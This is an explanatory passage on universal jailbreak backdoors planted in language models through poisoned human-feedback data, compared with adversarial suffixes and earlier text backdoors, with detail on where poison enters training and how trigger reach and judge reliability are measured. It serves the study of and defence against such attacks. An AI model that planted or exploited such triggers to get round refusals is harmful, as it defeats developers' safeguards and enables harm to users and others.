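# Universal jailbreak backdoors in language models, compared with adversarial suffixes and earlier text backdoors

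## Jailbreaks, backdoors and the training they attack

Companies that release chat models train them to refuse some requests, such as help with a weapon or a fraud. A universal jailbreak backdoor is a secret string, planted in such a model through its training data, that turns these refusals off. If a user adds the string to the end of any forbidden request, whatever its subject, the model answers. Without the string, the model behaves as its developer intended, and a tester who does not know the string is unlikely to find it by chance.

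Rando and Tramèr (2023) introduced the attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* and compared the planted string to sudo, the Unix command that lets a user run another command with administrator rights. The string resembles sudo in that it changes what is permitted but adds no content of its own. The user's request contains the question, and the model answers it using what it learned earlier.

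### The vocabulary

A jailbreak is any input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would normally refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead defines a jailbreak by intent, as a prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". That definition includes failed attempts. Experiments mostly count successes, so the first definition fits them better.

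Poisoning means altering a model's training data to change what the model learns. NIST's definition also covers tampering with the model's parameters. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker altered. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a particular string, called the trigger. Some authors use "trojan" to mean much the same thing. The model's clean behaviour is what it does when the trigger is absent.

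Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a harmless example. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities. Users often include a guess, and the model normally gives the right capital even when the guess is wrong. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put a short phrase before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user's guess. The resulting models still answered about 88% of questions correctly when the phrase was absent, but when it was present, those with a working backdoor agreed with the wrong guess nearly every time. Accuracy without the phrase matters as much as the backdoor's success, because an owner would notice a model that had become bad at capitals.

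A trigger that makes a model comply with forbidden requests is both a jailbreak and a backdoor, because "jailbreak" describes what an input does to a model and "backdoor" describes where a behaviour came from.

### How training produces refusals, and how it can produce exceptions

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The pre-trained model continues text fluently but has no particular habit of refusing anything, so developers add that habit with further training. As its example, NIST still uses the sequence of training steps that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

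They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example prompts paired with the desired answers. About 40 contractors supplied the answers for roughly 13,000 prompts. The steps after SFT make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers.

For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. Rando and Tramèr use a simpler method, in which one annotator writes a prompt, sees two answers and picks the more harmless. Both methods produce noisy judgements. OpenAI's contractors, for example, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

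The pairs then train a reward model, a second network that scores an answer to a prompt as human raters would. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the answer that the rater preferred, $y_l$ for the other one, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ for the score. Training minimises the pairwise loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

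where $D_{\text{pref}}$ is the set of comparisons and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The bracketed difference is the margin by which the preferred answer outscores the other, and $\sigma$ turns the margin into a probability that a rater would prefer it. With equal scores the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. A margin of 2 in the right direction brings the loss down to 0.13, and a margin of 2 in the wrong direction raises it to 2.13, so training works hardest on the pairs that the reward model gets wrong.

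This formula contains no term for harm. The rater's choice is the only information about what people want, so a dishonest choice moves the scores exactly as an honest one does. If the dishonest choices all fall on prompts that share a string, the reward model can learn to reverse its scores when that string is present, which is the weakness Rando and Tramèr exploited.

In policy optimisation, the last stage, the language model (the "policy", in the jargon of reinforcement learning) writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues maximised

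$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{RL}},\;y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the same probability for the fine-tuned model it started from. The term $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for the answer. The term with $\beta$ penalizes drift from the starting model, so an answer that has become ten times likelier than at the start is penalized by about $2.3\beta$. Averaged over the model's own answers, this penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The term with $\gamma$ rewards the model for still predicting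 ordinary pre-training text well. Ouyang and colleagues added it because RLHF had reduced the model's accuracy somewhat on standard language benchmarks. Many descriptions omit this term by setting $\gamma$ to zero.

The drift penalty keeps the model's answers close to those of the starting model, because the reward model was trained only on similar answers and its scores become unreliable on others. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty also keeps answers varied and stops the model from collapsing into a single high-scoring reply.

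Developers usually maximise this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO also uses clipping, which removes the incentive to move the model far from its version just before each update. Clipping is separate from the drift penalty, which compares the model with the SFT model throughout the run.

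How would a corrupted reward model corrupt the language model? With $\gamma$ at zero, Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution of the objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose a forbidden request has two possible answers, a refusal and a compliant reply. If the compliant reply scores higher by $\Delta$, the solution multiplies the starting model's odds of complying by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, or about 20 when $\Delta=3\beta$. If the reward model favours compliance only when a trigger is present, the odds rise only then. The resulting probability of compliance depends partly on how likely the starting model was to comply. An actual PPO run may not reach this solution, so the formula gives the direction of the effect, but experiments are needed to measure its size.

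Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the same solution, trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. It uses the preference pairs without a separate reward model, so a deliberately false preference label affects the language model directly.

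### Where an outsider's data can enter

The stages differ in how much of a training example an outsider gets to write, as the table sets out.

| Stage | What the stage consumes | What an outsider could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Text from the public web and other collections | Whole documents, on any page that the developer scrapes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with desired answers | Prompt and answer together, as a contractor or through an outside dataset; prompts alone, as a user |
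| Collection of preferences | Prompts, answers written by a model, raters' choices | Prompts and choices, but not the answers |
| Reward model | The stored comparisons | Nothing new; any poison comes from the stage before |
| Policy optimisation with PPO | Prompts | Prompts only; the model writes the answers and the reward model scores them |
| DPO | Comparisons | Prompts and choices; the answers too, if the developer takes the pairs from a public dataset |

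SFT looks like the easiest target, since the attacker can write out the exact behaviour they want. In RLHF the attacker can influence the model only indirectly. Rando and Tramèr expected this to make poisoning harder, because the annotator cannot control what the model writes during PPO or score it.

The attack also depends on which prompts a developer uses at each training stage, and this varies between developers. For InstructGPT, the PPO prompts came only from customers of OpenAI's API, while the contractors' own prompts went into the SFT and reward-model data. A malicious contractor could therefore have corrupted the reward model but could not have been sure that any PPO prompt would contain the trigger. A malicious customer could have submitted prompts (up to 200 per user, after OpenAI had removed near-duplicates) but had no say in the rankings. Rando and Tramèr assume that the prompts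 from reward-model training are reused in PPO, as Anthropic researchers had described in 2022, so one annotator's poisoned prompts reach both stages.

Screening the data for harmful content is not a simple fix, because preference data for safety training is supposed to contain harmful prompts and answers so that the reward model learns to give those answers low scores. Rando and Tramèr also point to developers who train on ratings from public chat interfaces, which would let millions of unvetted people contribute preference data.

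### What "universal" can mean

Authors use the word for at least three kinds of reach.

An attack reaches across prompts when one string works on many requests, including requests that were not used to make it. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses "universal" in this sense and rates such attacks as a stronger threat than jailbreaks built for a single request, since an attacker can reuse them with little adaptation. The survey calls them "triggers" even when they are images or strings that somebody optimised against a finished model. This can be confusing, because a backdoor trigger exists only if somebody tampered with the training.

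Working across topics is a stricter requirement than working on new requests. A trigger might work on hundreds of new requests about the one topic the attacker poisoned but do little on other topics, which is roughly what Rando and Tramèr found when they poisoned a single topic. New test prompts that resemble the poisoned ones can't show whether a trigger also works on other topics.

A string found by search against one model sometimes also works on another, which researchers usually call transfer. A backdoor trigger does not transfer in the same way, because it has no special effect on a model trained on unpoisoned data. It could still work on several models if their developers all trained on the same poisoned dataset.

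In "universal jailbreak backdoor", "universal" means that the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests in general, including requests and topics absent from the poisoned data. The term does not imply that the trigger works on other models.

### One fixed effect, a searched string, a planted key

Most earlier work on text backdoors concerned fixed-effect backdoors, whose trigger produces one chosen label, opinion or kind of output. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), a paper on defences, tests Rando and Tramèr's backdoor alongside several of these, including one that makes the model write insecure code and one that makes it produce gibberish. The victim of a fixed-effect backdoor is often an ordinary user who gets bad output without knowing why. NIST's taxonomy would class that as an integrity violation, and it has a separate category, misuse enablement, for attackers who want to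 get round a system's restrictions. With a jailbreak backdoor, the person typing the trigger is the attacker or somebody the attacker has told.

The same paper includes a case that falls between the two. A developer restricts a model to one subject, such as healthcare, and the trigger lifts the restriction so that the model helps with anything, including mathematics. The trigger does not produce one fixed output, but the help it unlocks need not be harmful.

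An adversarial suffix is a string that an attacker adds to a forbidden request to jailbreak a model, without having tampered with its training. The attacker finds the string by search on the finished model, usually with access to its weights. If the attacker optimises it on many requests at once, the suffix is universal. To the person typing it, a universal suffix can look just like a backdoor, because in both cases adding a string to a forbidden request gets an answer. But the search exploits a weakness the model already had, whereas an attacker who plants a backdoor creates the weakness and picks the string in advance.

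An attacker plants a universal jailbreak backdoor during training, like a fixed-effect backdoor, then adds its trigger to prompts to get harmful answers, as with a universal suffix. Rando and Tramèr claim that it is much more powerful than earlier backdoors on language models and significantly harder to plant. Both claims depend on how far the trigger's effect extends beyond the poisoned training examples.

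## How the reach of a trigger is measured

Researchers measure a trigger's reach by giving the poisoned model harmful requests that were not in its training data, with and without the trigger, and counting how often it complies. The result depends heavily on which requests they choose and what they count as compliance.

### Success, clean behaviour and the gap

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the held-out prompts, meaning test prompts that did not appear in training. Write $M(x)$ for the poisoned model's answer to $x$, and $x+t$ for the same prompt with the trigger $t$ added. Let $c(x,y)$ equal 1 if the answer $y$ complies with the request $x$, and 0 if it does not. The attack success rate (ASR) and the rate of compliance without the trigger, $C_0$, are

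$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c\big(x_i,\,M(x_i+t)\big),\qquad C_0=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c\big(x_i,\,M(x_i)\big)$$

The evidence for a backdoor is the gap, $\text{ASR}-C_0$. A high ASR alone is weak evidence, because a model that never learned to refuse would have both an ASR and a $C_0$ near 100%.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, report clean behaviour as "clean accuracy", which for a jailbreak backdoor is $1-C_0$. They add a measure of precision, near-trigger accuracy (NTA). If $t'$ is a string that looks like the trigger but is wrong, then

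$$\text{NTA}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c\big(x_i,\,M(x_i+t')\big)$$

An attacker wants ASR, clean accuracy and NTA all close to 1. None of these measures ordinary usefulness, so the same researchers also ran standard language benchmarks on their poisoned models.

The training data should exclude prompts that resemble the test prompts, not only exact copies. Souly, Rando and colleagues split their questions into training and test sets, then removed any training question that resembled a test question. They also dropped questions that the original model answered without a trigger, because these would raise the attack success rate even if the trigger had no effect.

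### Ruling out other explanations

A string might jailbreak even an unpoisoned model, either through its meaning (Rando and Tramèr tried "BeHarmfulNow" as one trigger) or by happening to act like an adversarial suffix. The control is to train a second model on the same data without the poison and add the same string to its prompts. If that model complies too, the string works without the poisoning. Rando and Tramèr ran this check with their main trigger and found that it had no effect on the unpoisoned model. If the unpoisoned model reacts slightly, the fair measure of the backdoor is the string's effect on the poisoned model minus its effect on the unpoisoned one.

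A poisoned model may also respond less safely to any strange string at the end of a request, which can be tested with random strings. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams searched for the hidden triggers in five poisoned models. It scores responses on a scale where higher means safer. The first model averaged 2.78 with no added string, −12.09 with its planted trigger and −0.50 over five random strings, so random strings produced about 22% of the trigger's effect. For the other four models, the share ranged from 2% to 30%. The backdoors are clearly real, but a study of a trigger with a weak effect would need to account for the effect of random strings. These results don't show whether poisoning made the models sensitive to odd endings or whether such endings disturb any similar model. Running the random strings on an unpoisoned model would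 answer that.

Testing near-triggers can show how exact the match has to be. Random strings almost never resemble the trigger closely enough to do this. In the contest, one team submitted a string that lacked only the final exclamation mark of the planted trigger. It lowered the model's score to −7.326, compared with −7.521 for the full trigger and 1.766 for no string, so it had 98% of the full trigger's effect. In practice, the attacker had planted a family of strings in that model. A loose match makes the trigger easier to find by chance, and it lets a defender succeed without recovering the trigger exactly.

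NTA can also change during training. In one pre-training experiment, Souly, Rando and colleagues found that NTA fell after poisoning and recovered with further training on clean data, while the backdoor faded only slowly.

### Why an average is not enough

Suppose a researcher tests a poisoned model on 200 held-out prompts, 50 in each of four topics. The model complies with 4 of the 200 without the trigger. With the trigger, it complies as follows (the numbers are invented).

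| Topic | Compliant answers | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 of 50 | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| B | 46 of 50 | 92% | 81% to 97% |
| C | 44 of 50 | 88% | 76% to 94% |
| D | 6 of 50 | 12% | 6% to 24% |
| All | 144 of 200 | 72% | 65% to 78% |

The average success rate of 72% with the trigger, against 2% without it, is strong evidence of a backdoor, but it is not close to the rate in any of the four topics. The trigger is broad but not universal, because it works on about nine requests in ten in topics A, B and C and only about one in eight in topic D.

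The interval around the average does not show this, because it covers only the sampling error from drawing another 200 prompts with the same mix of topics. The researcher chooses that mix, and if only 10 of the 200 prompts had come from topic D, the same trigger would have averaged about 88%.

Compliance without the trigger also needs to be broken down by topic. If all 4 compliant answers given without the trigger were in topic D, the model already complied with 8% of requests there, and the trigger added only 4 percentage points.

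The table also has to list which topics the attacker poisoned. If the poisoned data covered A, B and C, the results show no spread to other topics. If it covered only A, the results for B and C are evidence of spread, and the result for D shows a limit to that spread.

Some popular test sets are poorly suited to a breakdown by topic. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, point out that 24 of the 520 prompts in the AdvBench test set ask for bomb-making instructions. Their own set, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts in six categories, with at least 50 in each: illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and discrimination, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. They calculate that 313 prompts are enough to estimate an average score to within 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 90% confidence in the worst case. The same calculation for 50 prompts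 gives 0.116. Fifty prompts can therefore show that a topic has failed outright, as D did, but they can't rank topics whose scores are a few points apart.

### Three instruments

The formulas assume that $c(x,y)$ is known, but researchers have to determine whether each answer complies. Because an experiment can produce thousands of answers, they usually use another model to judge them.

Rando and Tramèr scored answers with a reward model they had trained on unpoisoned preferences. They collected the poisoned model's answers to 224 random test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the mean scores. They removed the trigger from the prompts before scoring, so that any difference in score could come only from the answers.

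There is a further reason to remove it. Since the training loss of a reward model depends only on the margin between two answers to the same prompt, adding any amount $f(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$ leaves the loss unchanged. Training therefore never fixes where zero lies, and a mean reward of −5 has no meaning by itself. The difference between two answers does have one, because the unknown amount cancels:

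$$\big[r(x,M(x+t))+f(x)\big]-\big[r(x,M(x))+f(x)\big]=r(x,M(x+t))-r(x,M(x))$$

It cancels only if the reward model sees the same prompt both times.

Even then, the mean does not measure how often the trigger succeeds. A fall of 5 points could come from slightly worse answers to every request or from much worse answers to half of them, and a claim of universality depends on which of these happened.

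The 2024 contest also used a clean reward model. For each of the five models, the organisers averaged the reward over a private set of 2,300 questions. A team's score was the sum of the five averages, and the lowest score won. A single model can account for a large share of this sum. For example, the first model's planted trigger contributed −12.018 to the planted triggers' total of −37.733. Rando and colleagues also barred strings that contained their own instructions and strings that always produced the same harmful output. Without the second rule, a fixed-effect backdoor that made the model repeat one harmful sentence would have scored very well, even though the model never answered the questions.

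A safety classifier labels each answer safe or unsafe instead of giving it a score. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) used the classifier Llama-Guard-2 to count unsafe answers to the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The resulting percentage is easier to interpret than a mean reward, but it can be falsely reassuring. The percentage of unsafe answers did not rise consistently when the trigger was present, so a reader who saw only that result would have concluded that the trigger did nothing, when in fact it often made the models produce incoherent text.

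For their 2025 fine-tuning experiments, Souly, Rando and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify each answer as complying or refusing. They prompted it with a yes-or-no version of the StrongREJECT grading prompt. This judgment comes closest to the $c(x,y)$ in the formulas.

| Instrument | What it reports | Used by | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reward model | Mean score with no fixed zero | Rando and Tramèr; Rando and colleagues | How many requests the model answered |
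| Safety classifier | Share of answers labelled unsafe | Zhang and colleagues | Changes that leave the answer harmless but broken |
| Language-model judge, yes or no | Share of requests complied with | Souly and colleagues, 2025 | How specific or convincing the answer was |

Results on different metrics can't be converted into one another. A drop in mean reward in one study and an attack success rate (ASR) in another may both indicate a successful backdoor, but the numbers don't show which backdoor reaches further.

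### A compliant answer can be worthless

An attacker who types a trigger wants a usable answer. StrongREJECT, which is a grading method as well as a set of prompts, tries to measure that. A language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

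$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0. A gibberish answer that doesn't refuse also scores 0, because it gets the lowest rating for both specificity and convincingness. An answer rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.375.

Simpler graders are much less accurate. "A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" (2024) compared nine automated graders with human labels on 1,361 answers to jailbroken requests, using the median of five people's labels for each answer as the truth. The simplest grader counts an answer as a success unless it contains a phrase typical of a refusal. It overestimated harm by an average of 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its ranking of jailbreak methods by effectiveness correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.394). The paper's own grader, StrongREJECT, overestimated harm by an average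 of 0.012, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.846 with the human one.

The researchers also tried to reproduce a published claim that translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 in 43% of cases. The answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" reports two tests of the hypothesis that jailbreaks damage a model's abilities. The first applied 37 jailbreaks to requests sent to Dolphin, a model with no safety training and so no refusals to overcome. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The second test applied the same jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o, and those best at overcoming refusals also tended to lower its accuracy.

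This may not carry over to backdoors, because many of those jailbreaks rewrite or encode the request, whereas a trigger leaves it intact and adds a short string. But poisoning can itself damage a model. In the sample answers that Rando and Tramèr print, models with 10% of their data poisoned sometimes respond to a triggered request with only "Yes!" or "Got it!", and to the same request without the trigger with a row of dots. A reward model trained to prefer harmless answers should score the agreement low and the dots much higher, yet the attacker learns nothing from the agreement, and any owner would notice the dots. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that some outputs are useless but argue that their main result stands, since the models did maximise the reward they were trained on. That is a fair defence of the claim that poisoning installed a backdoor, but a weaker defence of the claim that the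 backdoor is powerful.

An easy check would be to add the trigger to harmless questions. If the poisoned model still answers them correctly, the trigger has removed a restriction. If its accuracy drops sharply, some of the "unsafe" answers may just be faulty output.

An answer's usefulness depends on the model's general ability. Souly, Rando and colleagues note that a more capable model can get a higher harmfulness score for that reason alone. Partly to avoid this problem, they used a backdoor that switches the answer from English to German in some experiments, since whether an answer is in German hardly depends on its quality.

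### How reliable the judges are

Recent studies that check automated judges against people reach sharply different results. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini agreed with one human rater on 82.3% of 288 answers and with another on 81.2%. The two raters agreed with each other on only 76.0%, so the human labels are also an unreliable standard. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, finds that the size and kind of error depend on both the judge and the model under test. Llama Guard labelled many harmless answers unsafe. A GPT judge made this mistake less often but agreed especially poorly with people on answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3.

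*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results, finding that four safety judges had accuracy close to chance when compared with 6,642 human labels. On answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to plain harmful requests, a HarmBench classifier was right as little as 45% of the time. Yet the same classifier had looked almost unbiased in the 2024 StrongREJECT comparison, with an average overestimate of 0.013.

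The choice of answers probably explains much of the conflict. The 2026 audit gave people only answers that a StrongREJECT grader had flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The 2024 comparison kept those refusals, and the HarmBench classifier's average error was 0.090 over all answers but 0.239 over those that people had rated at least partly harmful. The coin-flip figure therefore describes a judge's accuracy on difficult cases, not across a whole experiment. Difficult cases are rare when a backdoored model refuses clearly without the trigger and answers fully with it, but common when it produces half-answers and odd text.

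False alarms matter more when an attack gets many attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, then 100 harmless answers to one request have an 87% chance of including at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes an attack based on repeated sampling that had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms. Rando and Tramèr took a single answer per prompt, so comparing their backdoor with a search attack that keeps the best of many answers would favour the search attack.

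The audit's correction multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also call harmful. This can only lower the rate, because it leaves out harmful answers that the judge missed. If $\hat p$ is the reported rate, $v$ the precision and $m$ the share of unflagged answers that in fact comply, the full correction is

$$p=\hat p\,v+(1-\hat p)\,m$$

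Estimating $m$ means having people read answers that the judge passed as safe, which is tedious because most of them are.

This work is hard to avoid when measuring universality, because the audit also found that judges' accuracy varies by topic. In topic D, the judge counted 6 compliant answers in 50. If people read all 50, confirmed 5 of the 6 and found 9 more that the judge had missed, the rate would rise from 12% to 28%. Adding more judges may not help, because on several kinds of request in the audit, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

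## Earlier text backdoors: a trigger with one fixed effect

The first backdoors in deep neural networks affected image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector of US traffic signs on data that included stop signs with a small sticker, labelled as speed-limit signs. The detector classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed limits, while its accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within three points of an unpoisoned detector's. After retraining on Swedish signs, a backdoored detector still lost about 13 points of accuracy when the sticker was present. Gu and colleagues explained the idea by imagining two networks, one that classifies the sign and another that detects the sticker and, when it is present, replaces the first network's answer with the attacker's; poisoning trains a single network to do both.

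### Rare words that force a label

By 2020, people commonly downloaded a pre-trained language model and fine-tuned it for their own task. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, tested whether a backdoor in the downloaded model would survive fine-tuning. They altered the weights of BERT, then widely used for classifying text, so that rare letter pairs such as "cf" pushed it towards one label. A victim's data would seldom contain such strings, so fine-tuning would do little to undo the association.

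The researchers then fine-tuned the model on clean data for three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, detecting toxic posts and detecting spam. In each case the trigger was meant to force the favourable label (positive, not toxic, not spam). They measured the label flip rate, the share of test inputs from the other class that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen class. This is the attack success rate (ASR) of a classifier backdoor.

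| Task | Flip rate, unpoisoned model | Flip rate, poisoned model | Score without the trigger, unpoisoned and poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 4.2% | 100% | 92.9 and 92.3 |
| Toxicity | 7.3% | 100% | 80.2 and 79.3 |
| Spam | 0.4% | 57.8% | 99.0 and 98.8 |

These figures come from the strongest version of the attack and assume that the attacker had the victim's training data. For sentiment, the flip rate was still 100% when the attacker had only reviews from other websites. The trigger worked on unseen inputs and anywhere in the sentence, but it could not affect other tasks because each fine-tuned model performed only one.

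A trigger's effect can depend on the rest of the input. Kurita and colleagues found spam emails harder to flip than film-review sentences, even though they put 30 trigger words into each email and only one into each sentence. They suspected that the trigger could not always outweigh the strong signals in spam, such as repeated get-rich-quick offers. A cruder method did flip 97% of spam emails, but it also wrecked the model's ability to detect spam without the trigger. Length may matter too. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) reports that a single trigger worked less well on long texts, and that the effect recovered when triggers appeared every ten words.

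An attacker who adds "cf" to a toxic comment to get it past a filter is much like the user of a jailbreak trigger, since both use a secret string to defeat a safeguard. But the filter only outputs a label, so the attacker still has to write the comment, whereas a jailbroken model can write the harmful text for the user.

Kurita and colleagues also used the names of five technology companies as triggers for positive sentiment. The flip rate was again 100%, with 92% accuracy on ordinary reviews. People can set off this backdoor without knowing about it, since anyone who criticises one of the companies will type its name.

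### A phrase that changes a model's judgement

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used such natural phrases as triggers. Their attacker can only add examples to the training data and cannot change the model's weights directly. To make the model treat "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive, the attacker could add negative sentences about the film and label them positive. A suspicious owner could find those examples by searching for the title, so the researchers also made poisoned examples that share no words with the phrase.

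This works because the attack depends on how an example changes the model during training, and quite different texts can change it in similar ways. The researchers started from examples that contained the phrase and replaced words one at a time, using an estimate of each replacement's effect on the trained model, until none of the phrase remained. The results often read as broken English.

They tested three phrases on a sentiment classifier, using 100 negative sentences for each. Fifty poisoned examples that contained the phrase made the model call every test sentence positive. With 50 concealed examples, which did not contain the phrase, the success rate for the James Bond title was 49%. Accuracy on other sentences fell by at most 0.1 points. Fifty examples are less than 0.1% of the 67,439 in the training set, but most of those are sentence fragments. As a share of whole sentences only,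 50 examples are about 0.7%.

Concealment helped the poisoned examples escape a search for odd text. When the researchers ranked the training sentences from least to most probable under GPT-2, a defender who read the first 622 would have found only 18 of the 50 poisoned examples.

Wallace and colleagues also attacked two kinds of model that generate text. They poisoned a language model trained on Reddit comments so that it would write negative things after the words "Apple iPhone". This was harder than flipping a label. Fewer than 50 poisoned examples had little effect, even when they named the phone. With 150 concealed examples, nearly 20% of the generated passages were negative. In a German-to-English translation model, they made "iced coffee" come out as "hot coffee". With more than 30 poisoned examples containing the phrase, the error appeared in all 36 test sentences. Concealed examples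 produced it in just over 40%, and for these the researchers relaxed their rule to allow the word "coffee".

In all three settings the trigger worked in sentences that were not in the training data, but each model again had only one task. Wallace and colleagues described their aim as making any phrase a "universal trigger for a desired prediction", three years before Rando and Tramèr used "universal" for jailbreak backdoors. Wallace's phrase means that one trigger works on many inputs and always produces the same prediction. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) applies indirect poisoning to models that write out their reasoning.

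### Spreading to tasks that nobody poisoned

Instruction tuning is SFT on a large mixture of tasks, each described in words. The resulting model can perform many tasks, including some it never trained on. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether a backdoor spreads across tasks in the same way. They used Tk-Instruct, an open instruction-tuned model, in sizes from 770 million to 11 billion parameters.

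In their first experiment, the trigger phrase was meant to make the model judge any text favourably, whether the task was to rate a review or to detect hate speech. They trained on ten datasets, five of which they had poisoned, and tested on 13 other tasks. The test inputs were negative texts in which they had replaced a name with "James Bond". With 100 mislabelled examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misjudged 92.8% of the test inputs. When every poisoned example was correctly labelled, leaving no errors for a human checker to find, the rate was 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. Even a negative phrase, "this talentless actor", could be made to work as a trigger for favourable judgements.

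Results varied between tasks, which the average doesn't show. In a separate comparison of two ways to choose 100 mislabelled examples, random choice gave 83.8% on unseen sentiment tasks but only 37.7% on unseen toxicity tasks. The researchers' selection method gave about 70% on both. The backdoor's spread therefore depended on which examples the attacker chose, as well as how many.

In the second experiment, the phrase was meant to spoil the model's output on any task, and the 119 test tasks belonged to categories absent from training. In the more effective version, the poisoned examples taught the model to answer with the trigger phrase itself. Scores on the test tasks fell by 39.3 points on average when the phrase appeared. An unpoisoned model also does worse on such inputs, because replacing a name with the phrase can make the reference answer wrong, but in one comparison its scores fell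 by only 8.1 points. Without the phrase, the poisoned model scored slightly higher than the unpoisoned one (47.4 against 46.2).

Instead of repeating the phrase as it had been trained to, the poisoned model often produced a single character or nothing. Its answers averaged two characters, against 27 for the unpoisoned model. On new tasks, the trigger damaged the output more reliably than it produced the exact behaviour. Such a trigger is enough for an attacker who wants to make a service fail on a particular subject, and other researchers have since planted similar denial-of-service triggers during pre-training. Fixed-effect backdoors have also appeared in software agents.

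The backdoor had a much larger effect when Wan and colleagues spread a fixed total of 756 poisoned examples over more tasks. With only two poisoned tasks, the average drop was 10.6 points, hardly more than the unpoisoned model's 8.1. With 18 tasks, it ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points between training runs, and with 36 it was consistently between 42.9 and 46.0. This is good evidence that a backdoor can spread beyond the poisoned tasks, and that poisoning only a few tasks may not be enough to make it do so.

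Wan and colleagues warn that larger models are easier to poison, but their two experiments gave conflicting results. In the first, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the errors the attacker intended as the 770-million-parameter model. In the second, the largest model lost fewer points than the smallest (25.0 versus 36.9).

### A fixed effect planted through feedback

In all of these attacks, the attacker had some control over the labels or outputs in the training data, or over the weights. An RLHF annotator, however, can usually only choose the better of two answers. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) showed that such choices are enough to plant a fixed effect. It also describes an earlier RLHF attack by Shi and colleagues, in which an inserted word led the reward model to favour positive sentiment.

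The backdoor in *RLHFPoison* makes answers longer, and therefore more expensive, since many companies charge by the token. The researchers reversed 5% of the preferences in a public set of comparisons about harmlessness, choosing pairs in which the rejected answer was much longer than the preferred one. For the backdoor version, they reversed only comparisons whose question contained the word "How", then trained a reward model and a 7-billion-parameter language model in the usual way.

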